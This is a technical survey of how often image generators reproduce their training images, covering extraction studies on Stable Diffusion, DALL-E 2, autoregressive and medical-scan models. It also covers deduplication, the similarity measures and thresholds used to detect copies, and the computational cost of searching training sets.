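### What 94 images in 175 million means

The best-known count of copies also comes from Carlini and colleagues. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in total. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical to one another, then compared the flagged images with the training set. By pixel distance, 94 were near copies. They inspected the top 1,000 candidates by eye and found 13 more, for a total of 107. The preprint gave the total as 109, and later work repeats that figure, including *Cyclic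 Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026).

Of the extracted images, 58 percent were photographs of a recognisable person, 17 percent showed products for sale, 14 percent were logos or posters, and the rest were other art or graphics. Some were very close to the original, with a typical difference below 5 percent of the pixel range. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 2 percent.

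The model reproduced 94 distinct training images, each at least 10 times in 500 attempts, so the 175 million generated images contained at least 940 copies. For the captions of those 94 images, at least 2 percent of the output was copies. Dividing 175 million by 94 gives about one copy in 1.9 million images, which understates the rate because it counts each copied training image only once.

There may have been many more, because the search could only detect images that came out often. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a caption passes the threshold of 10:

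| Chance that one attempt produces the copy | Expected copies in 500 attempts | Chance of at least 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 5 | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | 54% |
| 4% | 20 | over 99% |

If each of the 350,000 captions had produced its image once in 1,000 attempts, there would have been about 175,000 copies, and the search would almost certainly have found none. The number of memorised images it found is therefore a minimum. It also can't be used as a rate for ordinary users, because the researchers chose the captions most likely to produce copies.

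The Imagen test used only the 1,000 most duplicated captions and found 23 memorised images. The paper calls this a significantly higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison isn't fair because Stable Diffusion's 107 images came from 350,000 captions. Its own 1,000 most duplicated captions might have had a similar rate to Imagen's. The test on isolated images is a better comparison, and it also found more memorisation in Imagen.

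CIFAR-10 is small enough to compare every generated image with every training image. Carlini and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of the collection and generated about a million images in total. They found near copies of 1,280 training images, about 2.5 percent of the collection. They also tested models that others had trained on the whole collection. A million images from each of two diffusion models included near copies of 232 and 301 training images, while five GANs produced near copies of between 49 and 150 each.

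At 301 in a million, a training image that hasn't been copied before turns up about once in 3,500 outputs. Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 images from their CIFAR-10 model, but they used a stricter test and may have generated too few images to see one.

### The rate for ordinary prompts

To estimate how often ordinary users receive copies, Somepalli and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate an image for each of 100,000 prompts written by real users. They compared the results with about 400 million images, roughly 40 percent of the training collection. About 1.2 percent of the generated images had a similarity score above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings match perfectly.

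A picture with that score is typically a partial copy that shares an object or a background with its match, so most of these were probably not near copies. Some were false alarms, pictures with so little texture that they scored as similar to other plain pictures. Somepalli and colleagues don't say how many, so the true rate could be well below 1.2 percent.

The search may also have missed copies, because it covered only part of the collection. Scaling its result up to the full collection gives matches for about 3 percent of images, but this estimate is unreliable because it assumes that matches are spread evenly. The same calculation gives an impossible figure of more than 300 percent for the 2022 study, in which 1.88 percent of the 9,000 generated images scored above 0.5 in a search of less than 0.6 percent of the training data. The 12 million images in that search probably contained far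 more than their share of matches, because they came from the most attractive part of the collection, which the model had trained on again at the end.

Some prompts gave users no reason to expect a copy. One user asked for a flower made of fire on a black background, in the style of a named illustrator. The closest training image was a picture of orchids by someone other than that illustrator.

### How deduplication worked for DALL-E 2

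OpenAI noticed that early internal versions of DALL-E 2, its text-to-image generator, sometimes reproduced training images. To measure how often, it generated one image for each of 50,000 prompts from the training set, ranked the results by similarity to the prompt's own training image, and inspected the top matches by hand. It found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1 percent.

That is still a much higher rate than Carlini and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion. Only about 1 in 3,300 captions produced a memorised image, even though they chose captions whose images were duplicated in the training data and generated 500 images for each. The standards for a copy differed, so the exact ratio between the rates is not very meaningful, but the gap shows that one generator's rate does not reliably predict another's.

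Almost all the images that the early DALL-E 2 models copied were simple vector graphics, which contain little information and so are easy to memorise. All the copied images also had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the data might contain drawings of the same clock at one o'clock, two o'clock, and so on.

OpenAI therefore decided to keep only one image from each group of similar ones. Comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so the researchers sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar images and compared only those in the same cluster. In a test on part of the data, this found 85 percent of the duplicate pairs. It missed the rest because the two images in each pair were in different clusters.

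Clustering a different random part of the data puts the boundaries elsewhere, so a pair that one clustering separates may end up together in another. With five clusterings, the method found 97 percent of the pairs. If each clustering had missed a random 15 percent, five together would have found 99.99 percent, so some pairs must be likely to be separated in any clustering.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the training data. The researchers worried that this would harm the model, since pictures of a clock at different times could help it learn to tell the time. They trained two models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the deduplicated data. Human judges slightly preferred the images from the model trained on deduplicated data.

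They then repeated the test with the same 50,000 prompts. The new model didn't reproduce the image paired with any of them. They also searched the whole training set for the nearest neighbour of each generated image, in case the model had copied a different image, and found no copies. The earlier test had found hundreds, so this is strong evidence that deduplication removed most of the copying. But they generated only one image per prompt, so the test would probably have missed an image that the model reproduces from its caption once in a hundred attempts.

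Deduplication was much less effective on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,275 of its 50,000 images as near-duplicates and trained again, but the number of extracted images fell only from 1,280 to 986. The remaining set of about 45,000 images is small enough for a model to memorise some that appear only once. Carlini and colleagues expect deduplication to work better on larger training sets, where they saw a stronger connection between duplicates and copying.

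### Partial copies that survive deduplication

Ordinary deduplication can miss images that are identical except in one area. A shop might photograph a furnished room once and change the colour of the carpet for each product it sells. Because the whole pictures differ, the software may keep them all, and the model then trains on the same room many times. It learns to reproduce the room but still varies the carpet.

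Webster found these copies by ignoring the part of the picture that varies and comparing the rest. The table counts the captions that led to a copy in six models. Some of the near copies are of a different training image from the one the caption belonged to.

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Near copies | Partial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 108 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 4 | 21 |
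| DeepFloyd IF | yes | 2 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | unknown | 7 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | no | 87 | 29 |
| RealisticVision | no | 105 | 32 |

Between the first and second versions of Stable Diffusion, the number of near copies fell by 96 percent, while partial copies fell by only about half. Webster's text mentions no full copies from the second version, although the published table lists four. We would expect this pattern if deduplication removed whole-image duplicates but left the templates in place, although the versions also differ in other ways and Webster searched them by somewhat different methods.

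These counts can't be read as rates, because Webster tried only captions that had looked promising on Stable Diffusion 1 when testing DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney. The Midjourney test covered about 100 prompts, entered by hand, and produced 15 copies. These copies suggest that Midjourney, whose developer hadn't disclosed its training data, had trained on some of the same web images.

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that users fine-tuned on other pictures. Both still copied many of the original model's training images, so fine-tuning on new data doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised.

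Sharma and Martiniani found more of these templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions. The images they recovered included stock photographs, watermarks and two living rooms that shops use to display wall art. The layout of the rooms stayed the same while the pictures on the walls changed. A reverse image search found near-identical rooms on the web, and Somepalli and colleagues had already reported the same two rooms among the model's copies in 2023.

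### Newer image generators

Much of the research on memorisation still uses these old models. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) tests Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and RealisticVision, using captions and images that Webster had identified. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) includes SDXL, a larger successor, but notes that few verified pairs of captions and copied images exist for it. The researchers therefore fine-tuned SDXL on 51 of Webster's pairs to make it memorise them, so their results don't show how often the released model copies training images.

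The 1.2 percent figure for ordinary prompts therefore describes a model from 2022, and there's no sound way to apply it to a current commercial generator. If a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't search it for matches. They can only test images they suspect were in it, as Webster did with Midjourney.

In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested three families of autoregressive transformers, which work on pieces of an image called tokens. All were trained on ImageNet. For each model, they selected the 5,000 training images it predicted most accurately, gave it the first part of each and let it complete the rest. The largest VAR model, with 2.1 billion parameters, produced near copies of 698 images, the largest RAR model 36 and the largest MAR model 5. The smaller versions produced none.

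When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same test on images the models hadn't trained on, no completion was a copy. The first part of an image gives the model a lot of information, but in this test it wasn't enough to produce a copy on its own, so the missing part must have come from the model. None of the 698 copies matched the original's tokens exactly, so these were near copies too.

Kowalczuk and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, which they say extracted only 50 images from diffusion models in 175 million attempts. This exaggerates the difference, because Carlini and colleagues gave the model only a caption, and 50 counts only the copies they could identify before the first false alarm, out of 107 in total. The count of 698 is evidence of how much a large autoregressive model stores, not of how often users who supply only a class name or a prompt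 would see copies.

That rate can be far lower. Somepalli and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes with a latent diffusion model, using only the class names. No image had a similarity score above 0.65, and they found no copies when they inspected the closest matches. Kowalczuk and colleagues counted an image as a copy only if its score was at least 0.75. The two tests used different models, so we can't attribute the difference in rates to the prompts alone.

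### Medical scans

Copying rates are highest in generators of medical images, which often train on only hundreds or thousands of scans. Hospitals would like to protect patients' privacy by sharing generated scans instead of real ones, and copies defeat that purpose. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, found that their models had memorised about 37 percent of the patient data and that 69 percent of the generated scans were copies of a patient's scan. These models used no captions, so captions can't explain the copying. Larger training sets and smaller networks reduced copying, and training for too long increased it.

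*A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, one set of models reproduced 59 percent of a small collection of angiography images and 33 percent of a larger collection of knee scans.

Researchers in this field use a definition suited to privacy. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) counts a scan as memorised if it preserves the anatomy that identifies the patient, even when the image is shifted, noisier or different in brightness. The paper cites work in which brain anatomy alone was enough to re-identify every patient. This definition covers near copies and some images that a pixel comparison would treat as new, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the rates for photographs.

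Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *RELICT-NI*, asked two senior raters to compare generated brain scans with the closest scans in the training set. The raters judged 45 of 50 generated head CT scans to be copies, but only 5 of 50 generated scans of the brain's arteries. The CT generator was a diffusion model trained on 774 scans, while the artery generator was a GAN trained on 1,782. The CT collection also contained two scans of each patient, taken within a day of each other, so every scan had a near-duplicate. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

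Rare cases are a particular concern in medicine because an unusual disease is both easy to memorise and likely to identify a patient. Scardace and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise images from rare classes more often than those from common ones. In *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI*, the generated outlines of healthy brain anatomy differed clearly from those in the training data, but the tumours were more similar to real ones, which the researchers attribute to each tumour's more distinctive shape and position. Captions may add to the risk. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) connects memorisation in chest X-ray generators with the traces that de-identification leaves in prompts.

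*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that diffusion models trained on smaller collections of medical images reproduced training images, while the researchers recovered none from models trained on larger collections. Each model was trained for 30,000 steps on one collection of small images and tested on 50,000 generated images.

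*CRAFT* (2026) reports no near copies from fine-tuned medical generators, even with only 454 training images. But its main test required a structural similarity above 0.95, a measure that drops when two images are slightly misaligned. The test would therefore have missed many of the images that Scardace and colleagues define as copies. In a second comparison, based on embeddings, the generated images were about as close to new scans as to training scans, which supports the result better.

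He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, trained MedVAR, an autoregressive generator, on 438,905 CT and MRI slices. They tested whether its output was closer to the training images than to similar images the model hadn't seen, and the result was almost exactly what chance would give. This rules out copying on the scale that Dar and colleagues found, but copied images of a few patients would hardly affect such an average.

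He and colleagues also tested how well the probabilities from the smallest of their four models reveal whether a scan was in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, they identified only 3.5 percent of the training scans. Kowalczuk and colleagues got a similar 3 percent for the smallest VAR model on ImageNet, but 95 percent for the largest, so the larger MedVAR models could retain much more about individual patients than the smallest one does.

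## Deciding whether two images are the same

Published copying rates range from zero to more than 90 percent of a model's output, partly because the tests differ. Each test uses a measure to score how similar two images are and a threshold to decide whether that score counts as a match. The strictest measure matches only identical files, while the loosest give high scores to images that merely show the same kind of thing.

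### Hashes

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 takes the bytes of a file and returns a string of 256 bits. Identical files always give the same string, and different files practically never do. Changing one bit changes about half of the string, so comparing hashes shows whether two files differ but not by how much. Saving a picture in another format changes its hash, even if the picture looks the same. Cryptographic hashes are therefore useful for finding identical files in a training collection, but using them to check a generator's output would miss every near copy.

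A perceptual hash changes little when the image changes little. The best-known one, pHash, shrinks the image to a small grey square, breaks it into waves of light and dark, and keeps only the broadest waves. Each of the hash's 64 bits records whether one wave is stronger than the median. To compare two images, a program counts the bits in which their hashes differ. Compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, so they change few bits.

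Two unrelated images should differ in about 32 of the 64 bits. If the bits were independent coin flips, the chance that two images differ in 10 bits or fewer would be about 1 in 100 million, and an image would have about 10 accidental matches in a collection of a billion. Many photographs share broad patterns, such as a light sky above dark ground, so the real number of matches is probably higher.

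Mirroring a picture moves its light and dark areas, which changes its perceptual hash completely. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) describes tests of PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook. Resizing or converting a picture changed its hash by at most a fifteenth of the distance that still counts as a match, but rotation and cropping made the hash perform much worse. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that most perceptual hashes handle rotation, cropping and mirroring poorly. A program can store extra hashes for the mirrored and rotated versions of every image, though in the PDQ tests this would have required a substantially different threshold. An image has far too many possible crops to store a hash for each.

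### Pixel distance

The root-mean-square distance compares two images of the same size value by value:

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the pixel dimension. The distance is 0 for an exact copy and 1 between an all-black image and an all-white one.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who extracted images from Stable Diffusion, counted a training image as extracted if the model produced a picture within 0.15 of it, a typical error of 38 steps out of 255. Re-encoding a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 would require a threshold of only 0.02, but Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone adds an error of about 0.05 to 0.07, so the threshold has to be much looser. To count near-duplicates within the training set, where no autoencoder is involved, they used 0.1.

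Edits that a viewer would hardly notice can defeat this measure. Brightening a whole picture by a fifth of the range can put it as far as 0.2 from the original, which is over the threshold. In an extreme case, shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel gives the maximum distance of 1. Cropping is a practical problem too, because Stable Diffusion trained on random square crops of non-square pictures. A program has to try 257 crop positions to compare a generated image with a photograph 768 pixels wide and 512 high.

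Pixel distance also gives false alarms. When Nasr and colleagues looked for copies of CIFAR-10 images with a threshold of 0.05, nearly everything they found was a blue sky or a green landscape. Two pictures of a clear sky have almost the same pixel values throughout, even if neither is a copy of the other.

A threshold of 0.15 worked for Stable Diffusion, but 0.05 was too loose for CIFAR-10, where accidental matches were more likely. With Stable Diffusion, the researchers had a particular training image in mind for each prompt, and they only considered pictures that the model had produced at least 10 times. With CIFAR-10, they compared a million generated images with the whole training set, which gave tens of billions of pairs that could match by accident. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that they contain little detail to tell them apart.

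### Distance by tiles

Many product photographs have the same plain grey background. Suppose two of them show different products, each filling a sixteenth of the picture, and the products differ by 0.4 while the backgrounds match. The distance between the whole pictures is √(0.4² / 16) = 0.1, so one would count as a copy of the other under the 0.15 rule.

To avoid such matches, Nasr and colleagues divided each 512 by 512 image into 16 tiles, measured the distance between corresponding tiles and kept the largest distance. In the example this gives 0.4, so the pictures no longer match. They used this measure to compare a model's outputs with one another before looking for the original in the training set.

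Using the largest tile distance makes the test stricter, so it can miss a copy with one changed corner. It also misses partial copies, because the part that varies gives a large distance. Using the smallest tile distance would find the copied part, but it would also match any two pictures with a similar patch of sky.

### Embeddings for copies and for resemblance

Programs usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. Which images count as similar depends on how the network that computes the embeddings was trained.

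The standard network for finding copies is SSCD. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines two images as copies if they come from the same two-dimensional source. A photograph and a cropped version of it are therefore copies, but two photographs of the Eiffel Tower taken a minute apart are not. To train SSCD, Pizzi and colleagues made two altered versions of each image and taught the network to give both versions similar embeddings, and to give different images dissimilar ones. The alterations included flips, crops, colour changes and blur. They also trained some versions of SSCD on images with added text or emoji and on mixtures of two images.

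Pizzi and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes neighbouring embeddings apart. When they gave this term more weight, the network became better at finding copies and worse at recognising what a picture showed. This suggests that one network can't easily be best at both.

CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, is at the other end of the range. Two different photographs of a golden retriever on a lawn fit the same caption, so CLIP gives them similar embeddings. DINO learns from images without captions and falls in between. Somepalli and colleagues compared ten networks on ten collections, some of which they made by putting part of one image into another. The table shows mean average precision, which is 100 when the correct matches rank above all other images in every search.

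| Task | SSCD | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the source of a patch pasted into another picture | 89.8 | 93.5 | 59.5 |
| Find the original when a generator has redrawn half the picture | 99.9 | 98.9 | 47.5 |
| Find the original when a generator has redrawn all but a small patch | 96.1 | 95.9 | 8.8 |
| Find other photographs of the same Paris landmark | 45.8 | 45.4 | 68.9 |

CLIP did best on the landmarks and much worse on the copies, which makes it a poor choice for finding copies. Even so, *Safer Prompts* (2025) treats a CLIP similarity above 0.85 as a high risk of infringement. A threshold like that will flag many pictures that share only a subject and may miss copied parts.

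DINO's results depend on comparing embeddings in chunks. Somepalli and colleagues split each embedding, compared the corresponding chunks and kept the highest similarity. They did this because comparing whole embeddings works poorly when a generated picture combines, say, a car from one training image with a tree from another. The picture's embedding can be close to both the training images' embeddings only if those are fairly close to each other, because the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from the generated picture's. If the two training images have nothing else in common, their embeddings should be far apart. On Stable Diffusion's output, SSCD and this version of DINO often flagged the same pictures, though DINO also found matches that were less alike pixel by pixel.

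Researchers don't agree on a threshold for embeddings either. Somepalli and colleagues used an SSCD similarity of 0.5 to look for copied content and 0.95 to count duplicates in the training data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) cites a study that set the threshold at 0.6. Pizzi and colleagues recommend 0.75, at which 90 percent of the reported matches were correct on the DISC2021 benchmark. A fifth of the queries in that benchmark are copies, so the percentage of correct matches would be lower for a generator that rarely copies.

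Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPAN*, avoid choosing a threshold. They measure each generated image's similarity to its nearest training image and report the value that only 5 percent of the images exceed. The score is useful for comparing models that copy a lot, such as those fine-tuned on small collections. But a model that copied training images in 3 percent of its output could get almost the same score as one that never copied.

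### Comparing the nearest image with its neighbours

A generated sky that is 0.04 away from its nearest training image is unremarkable if fifty other skies are almost as close, so relative criteria compare the nearest distance with the distances to other training images. Even with SSCD, the best match is often not much closer than the others. In an example from *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, the five closest images had similarities between 0.24 and 0.39, and the highest was only 0.03 above the next.

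For CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues divided the distance to the nearest training image x by a share of the average distance to the 50 nearest:

R₅₀ = ℓ(x̂, x) / (α × average of ℓ(x̂, y) over the 50 nearest training images y)

Here x̂ is the generated image and α is 0.5. A value below 1 means the nearest training image is less than half as far away as the average of the 50. In one example, a new picture of a sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as close. In another, a copied image was slightly farther from its original, at 0.07, but almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away.

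The second criterion is the one that Gu and colleagues used to count copies, which they took from earlier work by Yoon and others. It compares the distances d₁ and d₂ to the two nearest training images:

R₂ = d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

This criterion doesn't require the generated image to equal a training image, or even to be within a fixed distance of one. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses it.

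High dimension makes false alarms under this criterion very unlikely. If training images are spread evenly around a new picture, the nearest is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches the second nearest. The chance that it lies within a third of that radius is therefore (1/3)^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. That is about 1 in 59,000 for d = 10 and 4 × 10^−13 for d = 26. Real images aren't spread evenly, but the cut-off could clearly be looser. With a cut-off of 2/3, the chance for d = 26 would still be only 3 in 100,000. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses five cut-offs from 1/6 to 2/3, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

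The invented distances below illustrate the two criteria. In the second row, one portrait is 0.07 away and the other 49 neighbours are each 0.28 away. The average distance is (0.07 + 49 × 0.28) / 50 = 0.276, half of that is 0.138, and R₅₀ is 0.07 / 0.138 = 0.51.

| Generated picture | Nearest | Second nearest | Average of 50 nearest | R₅₀ (copy if below 1) | R₂ (copy if below 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
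| New picture of a sky | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Copy of a portrait that is in the training set once | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.276 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| The same, with the portrait in the set twice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.272 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the portrait in the set 40 times | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.112 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, a fixed threshold of 0.05 would wrongly count the sky as a copy and miss the portrait. Both relative criteria classify these rows correctly. But if the training set contains even one duplicate of the portrait, the second criterion fails, because the second-nearest image is then another copy. The first criterion still works with some duplicates, though with these distances it fails once the portrait appears 34 times.

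This is a serious weakness, because models copy duplicated images most often. Few of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had fewer than 100 near-duplicates in its training set. With that many duplicates, neither criterion would detect a copy unless the extra ones were first removed from the comparison set. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) strongly recommends removing duplicates before training, which solves both problems. The paper adds a second check on CIFAR-10, because pixel distance alone gave too many false matches. This check compares the embeddings of candidate pairs and accounts for how close training images normally are to one another.

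Pizzi and colleagues offer a similar correction for SSCD. They subtract from each similarity score a multiple of the image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a separate background collection. This lowers the score of a plain picture that resembles many others. The correction consistently improved accuracy, but it may cause real copies to be missed when they resemble images in the background collection.

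### Calibrating against photographs the model hasn't seen

A threshold is easier to justify if it comes from real images that were not used in training. The tester sets aside part of a collection, trains the generator on the rest, and measures the distance from each held-out image to its nearest training image. If the threshold is the distance below which 1 percent of the held-out images fall, the test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent on new photographs. If the generator copies, more than 1 percent of its images should fall below the threshold.

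Chen, Wang and colleagues published an audit of this kind in *FaceKit* (October 2026). FaceKit is a set of tools for studying rare genetic diseases that affect the face, including a GAN that generates faces for 50 of these diseases. The released generator was trained on all 4,559 available photographs, which left none for comparison, so the researchers trained a second generator in the same way on 3,602 photographs and held out 957 photographs of other patients. Splitting by patient matters because a held-out photograph of a training patient would make the reference distances too short.

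They generated 4,785 images, and the software detected a face in 4,746 of them. They then used three face-recognition networks to measure the distance from each detected face to the nearest training photograph of a patient with the same disease. No fixed threshold could separate photographs of the same patient from photographs of different patients without errors, so the researchers took their thresholds from the held-out photographs. They repeated the test on all 4,785 images with LPIPS, a measure of general visual similarity.

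| Held-out photographs below the threshold | Generated faces below it, ArcFace | AdaFace | LVFace | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.65% | 0.78% | 0.65% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 2.78% | 3.39% | 3.01% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 6.09% | 7.42% | 6.01% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 12.73% | 16.01% | 15.40% | 26.4% |

All three face-recognition networks flagged generated faces less often than real photographs of other patients. LPIPS flagged the generated faces more often than those photographs at every threshold from 2 percent upward. Chen and colleagues attribute the LPIPS result to lighting, pose and texture, which the generator learned from the whole collection. Their explanation is plausible because LPIPS distances were almost the same between photographs of one patient as between photographs of different patients.

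The low rates are partly due to generated faces differing somewhat from real ones, rather than to privacy. In a further test, between 90 and 94 percent of the images were closest to another image of the same kind, generated or real. This difference alone would put fewer generated faces below the threshold. A set could still contain a few copies even if its other images were unusually far from the training photographs. The 1 percent threshold is also imprecise, as it depends on only about 10 held-out photographs.

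The absolute rate is more reassuring, since 0.17 percent is about eight faces out of 4,746. Unless the networks failed to recognise them, near copies made up at most a small fraction of a percent of the output. However, this evidence is for the second generator, and the released one also trained on the 957 photographs. For the four diseases with only 13 to 19 training patients, the results were too uncertain to rule out an effect.

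The near-chance result that He and colleagues reported for medical scans relies on the same reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their copy test flagged 1.10 to 1.12 percent of the training images. Somepalli and colleagues instead compared how close generated faces were to training images with how close training images were to each other. This method needs no held-out images, but duplicates in the training set make the distances between training images too short, so a model that copies can look normal.

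### How well detectors find altered copies

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, tested hashes and embeddings while building a training collection of 104 million images. They first removed images with matching web addresses or similar pHash values. They then used SSCD to find 5.2 million more duplicates among the roughly 117 million images that remained. In their examples, flips, crops and changed backgrounds made the pHash values differ as much as those of unrelated pictures, while SSCD similarities stayed above 0.75.

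SSCD did less well in a stricter test by Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), whose paper *LCMem* compared 26 existing measures with their own detector. They used celebrity faces and four collections of medical images, and altered the copies with strong blur, noise, rotation, compression or changes in brightness or contrast. They set each measure's threshold so that it would flag 5 percent of new images when comparing them with the whole training set.

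| Measure | Chance that a copy scores higher than an unrelated image | Altered copies found at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LCMem | 99.3% | 69.6% |
| pHash | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| SSCD | 99.6% | 48.7% |
| Mean squared pixel error | 94.8% | 33.5% |
| DINOv2 | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| CLIP | 85.6% | 4.7% |

SSCD almost always separated a copy from a randomly chosen other image, but it missed half the copies at the threshold. The threshold depends on the closest lookalike in the whole training set, and some kinds of image, such as chest X-rays, all look much alike. Lookalikes are also a problem among ordinary web images. *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) reports that SSCD's precision score is about 61 on DISC2021 but only 23 on NDEC, which adds lookalikes that aren't copies.

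The ranking in the table is only a rough guide. Dombrowski and colleagues trained LCMem on images from the same collections, an advantage that SSCD and pHash didn't have. They also left out crops and flips, which pHash handles worst. Even LCMem missed three copies in ten. To catch 97 percent or more of the altered copies on three of the collections, it had to reject nine out of ten new images.

There is less evidence on how well these measures match human judgement. Gu and colleagues write that the cut-off of 1/3 matches human perception well, citing Yoon and others. Aubin and colleagues inspected pairs at different similarity levels and found that those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below were typically related but different pictures, such as separate frames from one series. The 0.15 rule missed about one in eight of the copies that Nasr and colleagues recognised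 by eye. In the last two cases the researchers were checking their own method, and independent viewers might have counted different pairs as copies.

Similarity measures are likely to differ most from human judgement on partial copies and famous images. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) examines a network that predicts how alike two pictures look on a scale from 0 to 5. Pictures that scored between 2 and 4 varied widely in how clearly they referred to a well-known image and how much they transformed it. A picture with a middling score could therefore reuse much of the original or treat the same subject in a new way.

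## What it costs to search the training set for each generated image

A generated image could be a copy of any training image, so a program that checks it has to search the whole collection. The first Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-2B, which contains about 2 billion images. Stored as raw pixels at 512 by 512, they would fill 1.6 petabytes, but a search can use much smaller summaries of them.

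| What the program stores | Bytes per image | Total for 2 billion images | Work to compare one generated image with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | 32 | 64 gigabytes | one lookup |
| Compressed code | 64 | 128 gigabytes | 1.3 × 10^11 table lookups |
| Embedding of 512 numbers | 1,024 | 2 terabytes | 1.0 × 10^12 multiply-adds |
| Pixels, 512 by 512 | 786,432 | 1.6 petabytes | 1.6 × 10^15 multiply-adds |
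| Pixels, 768 by 512, at all 257 crop positions | 1,179,648 | 2.4 petabytes | 4.0 × 10^17 multiply-adds |

Looking up a hash takes almost no time. The program calculates a storage address from the hash and looks only there, so the lookup is as fast for 2 billion images as for a thousand. But it finds only exact copies, and it can miss some of those if the program hashes the file rather than the pixels.

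Comparing embeddings instead of pixels saves the most computation. In their search for near-duplicates among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images, Nasr and colleagues put the saving at a factor of over 1,500, which is the 786,432 pixel values in an image divided by the 512 values in its embedding. That set contains about 1.3 × 10^16 pairs of images. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do at most about 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 12 hours to compare all the pairs by embedding and two years to compare them by pixels.

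Crops make pixel comparison even harder, because the program must try every possible alignment (last row of the table). SSCD's embeddings avoid most of this work because they change little when a picture is cropped.

### Why trees fail in high dimension

Databases normally avoid full scans by building an index. A k-d tree, for example, divides the points in half along one coordinate, divides each half along another, and continues until every cell holds only a few points. The search starts in the cell that contains the query. If the closest point there is at distance r, any closer point must be in a cell within r of the query, so the program skips the others.

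In high dimensions the program can skip hardly any points, because distances bunch together and r is almost as large as the distance to a typical point. Weber, Schek and Blott (1998), in *A Quantitative Analysis and Performance Study for Similarity-Search Methods in High-Dimensional Spaces*, worked this out for points spread evenly in a cube with sides of length 1. Halving the cube once along each of k coordinates produces 2^k cells, all within ½√k of any query. With about 100 points per cell, 2 billion points need about 2^24 cells, so every cell lies within 2.5 of every query. In 512 dimensions the nearest of 2 billion random points is typically more than 7 away, so the program has to open every cell.

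Tree indexes stop helping at much lower dimensions. Weber and colleagues found that a plain scan is faster on average above about 10 dimensions. They assumed that a disk reads consecutive blocks five times faster than scattered ones, so they counted an index as a failure if it read more than a fifth of the data. That ratio depends on the hardware, but they also proved that any index based on partitions or clusters reads everything once the dimension is high enough. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* likewise reports that a single query reads almost the entire index.

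The calculation assumes independent coordinates. Weber and colleagues conjectured that for real data the intrinsic dimension replaces d. Even the neighbour-based estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, 26 to 43, are well above 10.

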